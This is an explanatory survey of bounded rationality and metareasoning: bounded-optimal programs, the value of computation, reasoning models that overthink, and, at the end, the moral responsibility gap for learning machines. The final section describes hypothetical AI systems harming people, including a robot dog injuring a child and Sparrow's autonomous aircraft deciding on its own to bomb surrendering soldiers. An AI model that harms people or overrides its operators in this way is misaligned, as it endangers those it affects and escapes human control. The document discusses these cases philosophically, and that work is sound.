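If the chess computer has eight megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits, it can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of these programs play legal chess, but because their number is finite, at least one must have the best expected score. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists, whereas a perfectly rational one usually doesn't.

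This ends the regress, because the program determines how the agent will think. A program may still spend time deciding whether to search further, but that time delays its move and so affects the move's value. If the checking takes more time than it saves, some program that doesn't check will score higher. The score needs to cover many games, because the best program for one known position would play the perfect move at once without any search. Russell and Subramanian note that bounded optimality and type II rationality coincide in this special case. A program that has to handle positions nobody has seen can't rely on a stored answer.

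A bounded-optimal program will still make bad moves. Suppose it loses its queen because a shortcut that usually works fails in an unusual position. Simon would call the move procedurally rational, since it came from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad prefers to judge the procedure and the action separately, so a rational procedure can produce an irrational action. In one of his examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. It may be rational not to double-check every quick answer, but that doesn't make this answer any better. Thorstad's approach is more useful to a chess programmer, who needs to know that losing the queen was a mistake even if preventing it would lose more games than it saved.

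### A quick rule and a slow one

Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple kind of machine. Each program is a list of decision rules that the machine runs in order. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. When the deadline arrives, the machine follows the recommendation of the highest-quality rule that has finished.

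Suppose the chess program has a quick rule with quality 0.4, which takes 1 second, and a slow rule with quality 0.8, which takes 5 seconds. Instead of using an ordinary clock, an arbiter demands a move at a random moment between 0 and 10 seconds. If no rule has finished, the program scores nothing. The expected scores are:

- Quick rule alone: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- Slow rule alone: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- Quick rule, then slow rule: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52

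In the last case, the quick rule finishes after 1 second and the slow one after 6. The demand comes between those times with probability 0.5, and later with probability 0.4. Running the quick rule first delays the slow one by a second, which loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. But it gives the program something to play if the demand comes between 1 and 5 seconds, which gains 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

If the deadline is known to be 10 seconds, the slow rule alone scores 0.8 and the quick rule adds nothing. With a known deadline of 5.5 seconds, running the quick rule first would lower the score to 0.4, because the slow rule would not finish. Russell and Subramanian prove that one rule is always enough when the deadline is known. One rule is also enough when each second lowers the score by the same amount, as when someone keeps a taxi waiting. The best rule is then the one with the highest quality after subtracting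 the loss from its running time. In this example, that is the slow rule if each second lowers the score by less than 0.1, and the quick rule if it lowers the score by more.

The advantage of combining rules also depends on a signal, which Russell and Subramanian call a herald, that tells the program when the deadline has come. Otherwise, the program has to commit to a move without information about whether it is too late. If it waited for both rules to finish, it would score only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the slow rule alone would again be best.

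### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested these methods on a simulated mail-sorting machine, in which neural networks read the postcode on each letter. The deadline for sorting a letter is the arrival of the next one, which comes at a random time. A letter scores 1 if it goes to the correct bin and 0 if it goes to the wrong one, and the machine can also put it in a reject bin. The simulation had 40 networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40. The assumed accuracy of a network with running time *t* was 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% at *t* = 1 and 93% at *t* = 3.

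A real machine of the time used a single network. In the simulation, the best single network and the best sequence both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better. This was because a fast network in the sequence had usually produced an answer before the next letter arrived, so fewer letters went to the reject bin. The sequence's performance hardly changed when arrivals became more irregular, and its lead over the best single network grew.

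Simple rules of thumb were less reliable. Choosing the network that finishes in time for half of the letters worked well when letters came every second or two, but did much worse than the best single network when the average gap was over five seconds. Choosing the network that finishes in time for 90% of letters did badly when the average gap was three seconds or less.

A 7% gain that needs no faster hardware is valuable in a sorting office, although storing several networks normally takes more memory than storing one. The simulation also assumed that the designer knew both the accuracy curve and the pattern of arrivals. With that information, the best sequence was easy to find. A worse rule never needs to run after a better one, which leaves 2⁴⁰ candidate sequences, or about a trillion, but a method that builds the sequence in stages needs only about a million steps.

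### Nearly optimal programs

Exact optimality can be fragile, since a small change to the machine may change which program is best. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and usually deal with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do much the same. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants *k* and n₀ such that, for every rival program *l′* and every level of complexity *n* above n₀,

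V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

V* is the lowest value the program gets in any environment of complexity *n*, and kM is a machine *k* times as fast as M. A program that meets this condition is "basically along the right lines" and needs only a faster machine to match any other program.

How much this means depends on *k*. Russell and Subramanian also give a version of the definition that uses average performance, which the brute-force chess program could satisfy if *k* were 10⁵⁰. They say they would be happy with such a program only if *k* were not enormous.

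They show that *k* can be small for one purpose, which is building a single universal program that does well under any pattern of deadlines. Normally, the best list of rules depends on that pattern. The universal program runs the best program for a short deadline, then the best one for a deadline twice as long, and so on. In the chess example, if the deadlines are 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, it does nothing for the shortest deadline, then runs the quick rule three times and the slow rule once, which takes 8 seconds in all. On a machine four times as fast, it has the quick answer after 0.25 seconds and the slow one after 2. No program on the original machine can have these answers before 1 and 5 seconds, so the universal program on the faster machine does at least as well whenever the arbiter demands a move.

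The factor of four comes from the doubling. In its last attempt, the universal program may prepare for a deadline almost twice as long as necessary, and its earlier attempts together may take about as long as the last one. At every arrival rate tested in the simulated mail sorter, the universal program on the faster machine was quicker and more accurate than the specialised programs on the original machine.

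If there is no signal and each second is penalised, the universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, the quality that the specialised program would have reached by the time it acted. This is a form of Simon's satisficing in which the task's penalties determine the threshold.

### Resource rationality in psychology

Psychologists have used a similar idea to explain human thought. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, note that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given observation. They narrow the possibilities by assuming that people make rational use of limited resources such as time and memory. Lieder (2020) divides possible minds into those a human brain could run and those that would need more computation. A resource-rational mind is the best one the brain could run, which is close to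 bounded optimality with the brain as the machine.

Taking an agent's limited computation into account can make an apparent defect look useful. People forget things, for example, but they are more likely to need some memories again than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some researchers argue that forgetting is an advantage because it keeps the most useful memories readily available.

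Engineers use bounded optimality as a target when designing a new program, while psychologists use it as a hypothesis about how the human mind works. People's behaviour may show that the hypothesis is wrong.

### Ecological rationality

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues emphasise how well a rule fits its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to birds feeding where there are many insects but few in flight. A bird that picks insects off plants will do well there, unlike one that catches them in the air, but neither method is better everywhere.

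On this view, a shortcut can be more accurate than a complicated method while taking less computation. Robyn Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. All twelve unhappy couples fought more often than they made love, but only two of the thirty happy ones did. Gigerenzer's group later found that with small samples, counting the points for and against a prediction could be more accurate than linear regression, which calculates the best weight for each point.

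The reason is that a prediction can go wrong in two ways. Bias is error that remains on average, however many samples one takes. Variance is error that comes from fitting accidents of a particular sample. Leaving aside unavoidable noise, the expected squared error is

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. A flexible rule has no bias, so its error equals its variance, which is 20 divided by the number of examples. The simple rule is therefore better with fewer than four examples. Likewise, a chess program that has only a few games to learn from might do better by counting pieces than by fitting a separate weight to every feature of the position.

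In these results, a simple rule beats particular methods that fit a small sample too closely. The results are sometimes presented as a challenge to expected utility, but they do not show that a simple rule would beat an ideal agent. An agent with accurate probabilities would know how little it can infer from a small sample and would not fit the sample's chance patterns. The results still matter in practice because people and machines often lack accurate probabilities.

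The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* makes the stronger claim that in many circumstances rationality requires people to use fast and frugal shortcuts. If so, people also need a way to recognise those circumstances, because they can't tell from the shortcut itself when the circumstances have changed.

### Objections to bounded optimality

One objection to bounded optimality is that the best program may be impossible to find. The number of chess programs has 20 million digits, so no one can search through them all. John Binder showed that even finding the best simple list of rules can take exponentially many look-ups if the designer has to look up the probabilities of different deadlines one at a time. So in general, nobody can tell whether a program is bounded-optimal.

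Designers can use the standard to compare programs even if they can't prove that a program meets it. For example, they can estimate the value of two chess programs by having both play many games on the same computer, then keep the better one. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program is very likely to score at most ε + 2ε_q below the optimum. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the program is very likely to score within 0.04 of the optimum.

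The definition also leaves out the effort of looking for the program. A designer with a month to write a chess program has to decide how much of that time to spend on each idea, so the designer may face the regress that the agent avoids. Thorstad's separation of levels helps here, because the designer can be right to stop looking for a better program even if one exists.

The standard also depends on which environments the designer assumes. A designer who expects every deadline to be at 10 seconds has no reason to include the quick rule. If the deadlines are instead spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, the program scores 0.40 when it could have scored 0.52. Including the quick rule would not have lowered the score if the designer had been right, so a designer who is at all unsure should include it. The universal program offers more general protection against mistakes about timing, but it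 doesn't help if the quality estimates are wrong, or if a program tuned to play against grandmasters has to play against other computers.

Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, accepts that a way of proceeding can be called the best an agent can do only relative to a definition of success and the agent's limits. Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, saw poor prospects for finding a single right theory of bounded rationality. But the objection that such judgments are conditional applies to perfect rationality too, since the action with the highest expected utility depends on the probabilities and utilities. Bounded optimality adds a description of the machine, which for a computer is usually the easiest part to check.

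The most serious objection for psychologists is that almost any behaviour is optimal under some cost of computation. A chess program that always plays the first legal move it lists is optimal if that cost is high enough. In the earlier example, an observer can explain a program's use of the quick rule by supposing that each second costs more than 0.1, and its use of the slow rule by supposing that a second costs less. If researchers can choose the cost after seeing the behaviour, no observation can count against the theory.

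When behaviour doesn't match a rational analysis, researchers may change the assumed goal or environment, examine the psychological mechanism, or build computational limits into the analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. None of these is wrong in itself, since the original assumptions may have been mistaken. An explanation based on computational limits becomes convincing if researchers measure those limits separately, or estimate them in one task and use them to predict behaviour in another. This is difficult with brains, but an engineer can time each decision rule on a computer and then has to choose only how much to value that time.

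### A standard of correctness for software agents

In 2016, Russell was still proposing bounded optimality as the best formal account of intelligence. Foster has since used bounded rationality to ask when a software agent has behaved correctly. Programmers traditionally call a program correct if its output meets a specification, and treat its use of resources separately. Foster argues that this doesn't suit agents that plan their own actions. An agent may fail at a task and still have behaved correctly, if its decisions were reasonable given its information, time and budget. Conversely, an agent that spends thousands of dollars correcting a spelling mistake has behaved badly even if the correction is right.

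Foster suggests several ways to make this precise. Regret is the difference between the value of the best policy with full information and the value of the agent's own policy:

regret = V* − V^π

In the chess example, a program that knew each deadline beforehand could always pick the right rule. It would score 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.56, so running the quick rule and then the slow one has a regret of 0.04, and running the slow rule alone has a regret of 0.16. A satisficing criterion is a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only the combination of rules would pass. Regret is more informative, but a threshold is much easier to check, because testers can calculate regret only if they know what the best policy would have achieved, and they rarely know this outside small examples.

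Some failures are unacceptable however reasonable the agent's decisions were. Foster proposes preventing these with a safety envelope, a set of states that the agent must never leave. Proving that an agent will stay inside it may be intractable, because the agent might generate too many policies. Foster therefore recommends enforcing the most important limits with a small, separate mechanism. A chess programmer could do this with a timer that plays the best move found so far when two seconds remain. The program would then never lose on time because of a long search, and the programmer would only have to check that the timer works and that a legal move is always ready.

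The word "reasonable" weakens Foster's standard, because a developer could excuse almost any failure by saying that the agent did its best with a small computing budget. Psychologists can similarly explain almost any behaviour by assuming a suitable penalty for computation. The developer's excuse would be harder to make if the budget and the threshold had to be fixed before the agent started. Bounded optimality is stricter because it compares the agent with the best program that could run on the same budget. Since nobody knows what that program would score, testers would have to compare the agent with the best other program they could find.

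## Deciding how long to deliberate

A bounded-optimal program still needs a way to decide when to stop thinking and act. A chess program that uses the same amount of time for every move wastes seconds on forced replies and runs short in difficult positions. Choosing carefully what to think about can greatly reduce the work. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) point out that the computer Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second to narrowly beat Garry Kasparov, who evaluated about three per second.

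### The value of a computation

One approach is to treat each computation as an action with a cost, like listening in the tiger problem, and to run it only if the expected improvement in the decision exceeds that cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation *c* as

VOC(c, b) = E[max EU(a | b′)] − max EU(a | b) − cost(c)

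Here *b* is the agent's current belief state and *b′* is its belief state after the computation. Each maximum is taken over the available actions *a*, and E averages over the computation's possible results. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should act.

James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed the idea in 1968, Good as a way to control search in chess. In 1989 Eric Horvitz, Gregory Cooper and David Heckerman applied it to medical decisions in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory of metareasoning, or deciding which computations to perform and when to stop.

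The disadvantage of deliberating is easy to state when every second of delay is equally bad, but often the world changes while the agent thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, gives the example of a drone that must either use power to hover while it plans or drift. The paper represents thinking as the action of doing nothing, with whatever consequences that has in the agent's situation.

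### Anytime algorithms

An agent can choose when to stop deliberating only if its program has an answer ready at that point. An anytime algorithm produces a usable answer quickly and improves it for as long as it runs. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems made of several such algorithms, for problems where the optimal answer is infeasible to compute or not worth computing. Some anytime algorithms can stop at any moment, while others, called contract algorithms, must be given the time limit before they start. The doubling method in Russell and Subramanian's universal program runs a contract algorithm repeatedly with longer and longer limits, which turns it into one that can stop at any moment.

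A performance profile shows how good the answer is likely to be after each amount of time. Suppose a delivery company's route planner saves 10 km after one minute, 16 after two, 19 after three and 20 after four, and each minute of delay is as bad as driving an extra 2 km. The third minute saves 3 km but the fourth saves only 1 km, so the van should leave after three minutes, with a net saving of 13 km. A second planner saves nothing for five minutes and then 30 km in the sixth, which makes it the better choice, with a net saving of 18 km. But a manager who considered only the next minute would never start it, because the first minute saves nothing.

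If information is still arriving, the agent also has to decide when to start. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, illustrates this with invented timings. A text about a sports match arrives over three seconds, a question follows at four seconds, and the answer is due at four and a half. A program that waits for the question answers too late. Indexing everything as it arrives takes 3.25 seconds of work, including writing the answer, and always meets the deadline. Guessing the question takes at most 2.75 seconds of work but meets the deadline only if the guess is right. Indexing is therefore better if the program can do the extra work, and guessing is better otherwise.

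### A decision problem for computations

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, turned metareasoning into a decision problem of its own. An agent has to choose one of several options and can first run computations, such as simulations, that give evidence about them. The state of the problem is the list of results so far. At each step, the agent either runs another computation at a cost of *c* or stops and takes the option that looks best. A policy for doing this has the value

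V = E[max μᵢ − c × N]

where N is the number of computations it runs and μᵢ is the expected utility of option *i* when it stops.

Suppose a game-playing program can make a familiar move, which wins half the time, or an unfamiliar one whose winning rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A win is worth 1. The program can simulate games that begin with the unfamiliar move. After *s* wins in *n* simulations, its estimate of that move's winning rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

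Without a simulation, either move has an expected payoff of 0.5. A simulated win raises the estimate for the unfamiliar move to 2/3, and a loss lowers it to 1/3, in which case the program makes the familiar move. The two results are equally likely, so the expected payoff after one simulation is

0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.583

The simulation is therefore worth running if it costs less than 0.083.

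Later simulations are worth less because each one changes the estimate by a smaller amount. Hay and colleagues' calculation implies that after *n* simulations, one more can raise the expected payoff by at most 0.25/(*n* + 3). If each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, this limit falls to 0.01 when *n* is 22. After that, another simulation can't add more than it subtracts, so the best policy runs at most 22 and often stops much sooner.

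### Results about stopping

An agent using one-step lookahead, a simple rule, assumes that its next computation will be its last and runs it only if it is worth the time it takes. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this rule calls for another computation, the best policy does too. The agent can therefore err only by stopping too early, which it tends to do.

This happens in the example if the first simulation is a win. The estimate for the unfamiliar move is then 2/3, and a loss in the next simulation would lower it to exactly 0.5. No single result can make the familiar move look better, so one-step lookahead assigns no value to another simulation and stops. But two losses in a row would lower the estimate to 0.4. If the program runs a second simulation, and a third only if the second is a loss, the expected penalty for the extra simulations is 0.0133. The chance of two losses is one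 in six, and switching to the familiar move then gains 0.1, so the expected gain is 0.0167 and continuing is slightly better than stopping. Callaway and colleagues note that one-step lookahead is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before, as with the first of the two route planners.

The best policy also runs a limited number of simulations on average. Learning the exact winning rate of the unfamiliar move would raise the program's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.625. This gain of 0.125 is the value of perfect information, and no amount of simulation can add more. Each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, and the program could always get an expected 0.5 by stopping immediately, so the best policy can't run more than 0.125/0.01 = 12.5 simulations on average.

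This limit applies only to the average. Suppose the unfamiliar move wins either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the program assigns equal probability to each. If each simulation lowers the program's utility by 0.005, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of wins and losses differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average. But whenever wins and losses are equal, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be equal again two simulations later, so no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough.

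About once in 1,500 runs, the program is still undecided after 18 simulations. These have cost 0.09, more than the 0.083 that perfect information was worth at the start. The program should still continue, because it can't recover that cost and is in exactly the same position as when it began. In the earlier example, by contrast, equal numbers of wins and losses after many simulations would have meant that the two moves were about equally good, so the program could stop.

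### Why bandit rules solve a different problem

Programs that play Go have often chosen their simulations with rules made for bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and keeps whatever each pull pays. Trying a bad machine costs the gambler money, but simulating a bad move uses only computing time, and no more than simulating a good one. Bandit rules therefore avoid poor-looking options too much. They also don't specify when to stop, because they are designed for an endless series of pulls.

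In a standard bandit problem with independent machines, the gambler can score each machine using only its own record and always play the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that this doesn't work for choosing computations. Suppose option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and each option's two values are equally likely. Finding out the value of either option costs 0.2. If there is a third option worth 0, investigating A first is better, with an expected net payoff of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with B. If the third option is worth 1, starting with B is better, at 1.20 compared with 1.14. The best order changes even though A and B are the same, because the agent can now fall back on the third option if B turns out to be worth only 0.25.

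Hay and colleagues tested their approach in Pachi, a strong Go program, on a 9 × 9 board. One version used only UCT, a popular bandit-based method. The other estimated the value of information to decide which of its possible next moves to simulate, and used UCT for the positions further ahead. It stopped simulating when another simulation was worth less than a fixed threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With a basic allowance of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version.

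The advantage was largest with a medium allowance of simulations. With too few, stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little. The experiment is good evidence that the two problems differ in practice, although the researchers chose the threshold by trying several in the same kind of match. They also turned off Pachi's more advanced features, which would have made the effect harder to see.

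### The cost of choosing computations

Choosing computations also takes computation, so metareasoning faces the same regress objection as Good's type II rationality. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best way to divide time between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself. But they call the best solution "utterly impractical", because finding it takes appreciably longer than making the plan and may even require making the whole plan first.

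Lin and colleagues use a form of one-step lookahead to avoid this. At each step, the agent estimates whether thinking now is worthwhile, assuming that it will never think again, and then reconsiders at the next step.

Another reply is that a designer can have the agent learn in advance how to choose computations. Callaway and colleagues estimate the value of a computation with a weighted combination of quantities that are fairly easy to calculate, including its value if it is the last computation and the value of perfect information. The true benefit should lie between these two. A learning program finds good weights by practising on many sample problems. On Hay and colleagues' problem with two to five unknown options, the learned rule scored 0.654, which is 99.1% of the best possible score. One-step lookahead scored 0.60, and always running as many simulations as possible scored 0.20.

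They also tested whether the rule's benefit justifies the time it takes to run. In an imaginary emergency, a manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and can use one supercomputer to simulate the damage. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit.

The learned rule took a few thousandths of a second to choose each simulation, while the simulations took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even when Callaway and colleagues assumed that each choice took 3.6 seconds, metareasoning used up the time for at most one simulation, and the rule did better than dividing the simulations equally among the cities.

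This answers the objection for agents that repeatedly face similar problems requiring long computations. The comparison leaves out the resources used for training, and someone still has to decide how long training should last. The method also assumes that the designer has an accurate model of what each computation does. It would help much less if choosing a simulation took as long as running it.

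### Overthinking in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. They write it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes time and money. Their users therefore face Hay and colleagues' problem whenever they ask a question. For example, they may want to know whether another thousand tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer enough to justify the extra time and money.

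In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured this by forcing two open models to think for set lengths. If a model was about to finish early, they added "Wait", and when it reached the limit, they made it answer. The accuracy figures below are for DeepSeek-R1-32B on 60 competition mathematics problems. The last two columns are illustrative and assume that a correct answer is worth $1 and a thousand tokens cost one cent.

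| Increase in tokens | Change in accuracy | Expected gain | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2,000 | 28.2% to 37.8% | 9.6 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 37.8% to 46.5% | 8.7 cents | 2 cents |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 46.5% to 50.2% | 3.7 cents | 2 cents |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 50.2% to 53.8% | 3.6 cents | 2 cents |
| 8,000 to 12,000 | 53.8% to 55.8% | 2.0 cents | 4 cents |
| 12,000 to 16,000 | 55.8% to 54.9% | −0.9 cents | 4 cents |

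At these prices, the user should stop the model at 8,000 tokens, although its accuracy is highest at 12,000. The best length also depends on the problem. On another set of mathematics problems, it ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest to 7,500 for the hardest.

The diminishing returns are clear, but the evidence that long thinking does harm is weaker. A drop of 0.9 percentage points on 60 problems is about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues also examined 80 cases where a correct answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In one of these, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then wrote that it might have counted some twice and changed its answer to 198. Telling the model to "Wait" may have encouraged this. Accuracy also fell with length when the model wrote long answers unprompted, but models tend to write more about harder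 problems, so this doesn't show that the length caused the mistakes.

### Training models to think less

The 2024 work by De Sabbata and colleagues was an early attempt to train language models with the value of computation. For each question in the training set, a model wrote four lines of reasoning. Each one received the reward

reward = log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ × length

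"Answer" means the correct answer, and γ sets the penalty for each token. Reasoning that doubles the model's probability of giving the correct answer receives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, before the penalty. The researchers kept the lines of reasoning that scored above the average for their question, trained the model on them and repeated the process. Unlike the value of computation, this reward measures the benefit in hindsight, because it is calculated using the correct answer. The trained model has to predict from the question alone whether reasoning will help.

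An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 63.5% using 146 tokens per answer, compared with 61.9% and 215 tokens when trained with an earlier method that rewarded only correct answers. Across the tests, token use fell by 23% to 45%, depending on the model and the comparison. It fell more on easy questions, defined as those the models could answer without reasoning, so the models hadn't simply learned to write less about everything.

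In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin every answer by choosing one of three modes: little or no thinking, short thinking or long thinking. A correct answer in either of the first two modes received a higher reward than a correct answer in the long mode, provided it was short enough. An answer that exceeded its mode's limit, 1,024 tokens for the first mode and 3,000 for the second, counted as wrong. On 500 test problems, the mean length fell from the original model's 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. The model chose the first two modes mainly for easy problems, although its training included no difficulty ratings.

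It also shortened its answers more on problems that needed less reasoning, by 76% on primary-school word problems and by 12% on competition problems, nearly all of which need long reasoning. These results come from one small model trained only on mathematics.

An earlier version failed on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The model soon chose the same mode every time. Correct solutions were short at every difficulty level, and more thinking didn't make the failed attempts succeed. Extra thinking was therefore about equally useful on every puzzle, so the model had nothing to learn about when to think.

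Agents that edit software can also waste effort on reading. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that spent minutes studying a website's structure before replacing one icon. They propose that an agent should estimate which files it needs, try the smallest plausible edit and look further only if a check fails. In a simulator with 121 editing tasks, this method took 85% less effort than the most successful of the standard approaches and completed as many tasks. The simulator assumed that an agent could always make the edit once it had the right files, so the result is mainly about reading. A smaller test with GPT-4o on real software also found unnecessary reading, though less of it. The method needs a reliable check, because otherwise the agent won't detect a wrong edit.

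### Whether models ration their thinking without training

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models use computation sensibly without being trained to save it. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, February 2026) gave four models 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle had 3 to 16 on/off variables and a table of trials. The models had to find the two variables that determined the outcome. They could test one pair at a time or use each trial to eliminate every pair that didn't fit.

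With three variables there are only 3 pairs, and the models mostly tested them one by one. With 16 variables there are 120 pairs, and the models used elimination more often, though less so when it ruled out fewer pairs. Suppose 8 of the 16 variables are on and so is the outcome. This trial leaves 28 possible pairs if the rule is that both variables in the pair must be on, but 64 if the rule is XOR, meaning exactly one must be on. The DeepSeek models used elimination less for XOR puzzles, and the Qwen models hardly used it at all.

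Hu and colleagues found that models adapt their method to the puzzle, and conclude that models learn to use limited resources rationally without being rewarded for saving them. But the experiment didn't penalize token use, so it can't show whether the models chose methods to save tokens. They may have learned from examples that elimination suits large puzzles, or that it leads to fewer mistakes.

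*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven models on mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each exam had one token budget for all its questions, and the models could see how many points each question was worth. A sensible candidate would skip a two-point question that takes 8,000 tokens if the same tokens could answer several ten-point questions.

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on later ones. The correlation between a question's position and the tokens used on it was −0.48 in the longest exams, while the correlation between its point value and the tokens used was only 0.11. On the 20-question exams, the five smaller models seriously attempted about 40% of the questions.

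Fan and colleagues also estimated which questions offered each model the most points per token. In the ten-question exams, the models' choices matched these estimates no better than chance. The models used about a third of their tokens on questions they got wrong even when given each one alone with a large budget. When the easiest questions were worth the most, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower with the hardest questions first than with the easiest first. Telling the models to plan made them attempt more questions, but not more valuable ones.

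Dividing the budget equally and asking each question separately raised the average score by 5 points on the 20-question exams but lowered it by 2.6 points on the five-question ones. Part of the difference may arise because questions asked separately can't interfere with each other. All seven models were DeepSeek or Qwen, so the results may not hold for the leading models from other companies.

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Hu and colleagues tested whether a model changes its method when a single puzzle gets harder, while Fan and colleagues tested whether it gives up on one question to save tokens for another. Fan and colleagues' models also used more tokens on harder questions, as expected from the February study, though this effect weakened as the exams got longer. The studies do conflict over Hu and colleagues' broader conclusion. If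 models had learned a general ability to use limited resources rationally, they should have taken more account of the points.

The training methods described above don't fill this gap by themselves, because they set a fixed penalty or limit for each question. In an exam, using a token on one question means giving up the marks it could have gained on another. Hay and colleagues' 2012 Go program handled a similar problem by stopping when another simulation was worth less than it would probably be worth on a later move. It could do this because its designers had found a suitable threshold through trial games, but a model taking an unfamiliar exam has to estimate one as it goes.

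## Whether learning machines leave a gap in moral responsibility

An agent can do well by its performance measure and still hurt someone. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that adjusts its walk to save battery power. Nobody programmed it to gallop, but it learns that galloping uses less power, gallops around a flat and injures a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

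### Kinds of responsibility

People can mean several things when they call someone responsible for an injury like this. One is causal responsibility, which means having contributed to the injury. The dog caused it, and so, less directly, did its engineers and the parents. A falling roof tile can also be causally responsible, so causal responsibility does not imply fault.

Someone is blameworthy if it would be fair to resent or condemn them for what happened. This usually requires that they had control, meaning they could have chosen to act differently, and that they knew or should have known the relevant facts. An engineer who knew that the dog would knock children over and released it anyway meets both conditions.

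A duty to answer for an outcome is less demanding. The parents can reasonably ask the manufacturer what precautions it took, and it owes them a reply even if it did nothing wrong. Legal liability is a legal obligation, usually to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and some laws impose it without fault. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, also distinguishes a moral duty to compensate the victim from the legal duty.

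The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that these ideas sometimes overlap, and Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. But an insurer can pay for the child's treatment without having caused the injury or deserving blame. The argument that machines leave a gap is mainly about blame, so compensation alone doesn't answer it.

### Matthias's argument

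Matthias observes that responsibility for ordinary machines depends on control. If someone burns their house down while using a candle properly, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. People would not blame the technician, and society would bear the loss.

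Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and it falls into a hole that looked like easy ground. The operator gave no command. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. A system that uses reinforcement learning also has to explore, so its maker can't remove every error without stopping it from learning. The argument is:

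1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. The people who make and run a learning machine neither control nor foresee its behaviour in detail.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. Therefore, learning machines will cause some harms for which it is fair to blame no one.

Matthias argues at length for the second premise and says little about the third. He doesn't think giving up such machines is realistic, because simpler programs can't do the same work, so society will have to deal with the gap in some other way.

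### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

Sparrow argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned so much since then that its choices no longer reflect their work. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, as an officer does by firing artillery that may land off target. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more the weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Sparrow also holds that blaming a machine makes sense only if punishing it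 does, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would owe the machine something if they punished it and it turned out to be innocent.

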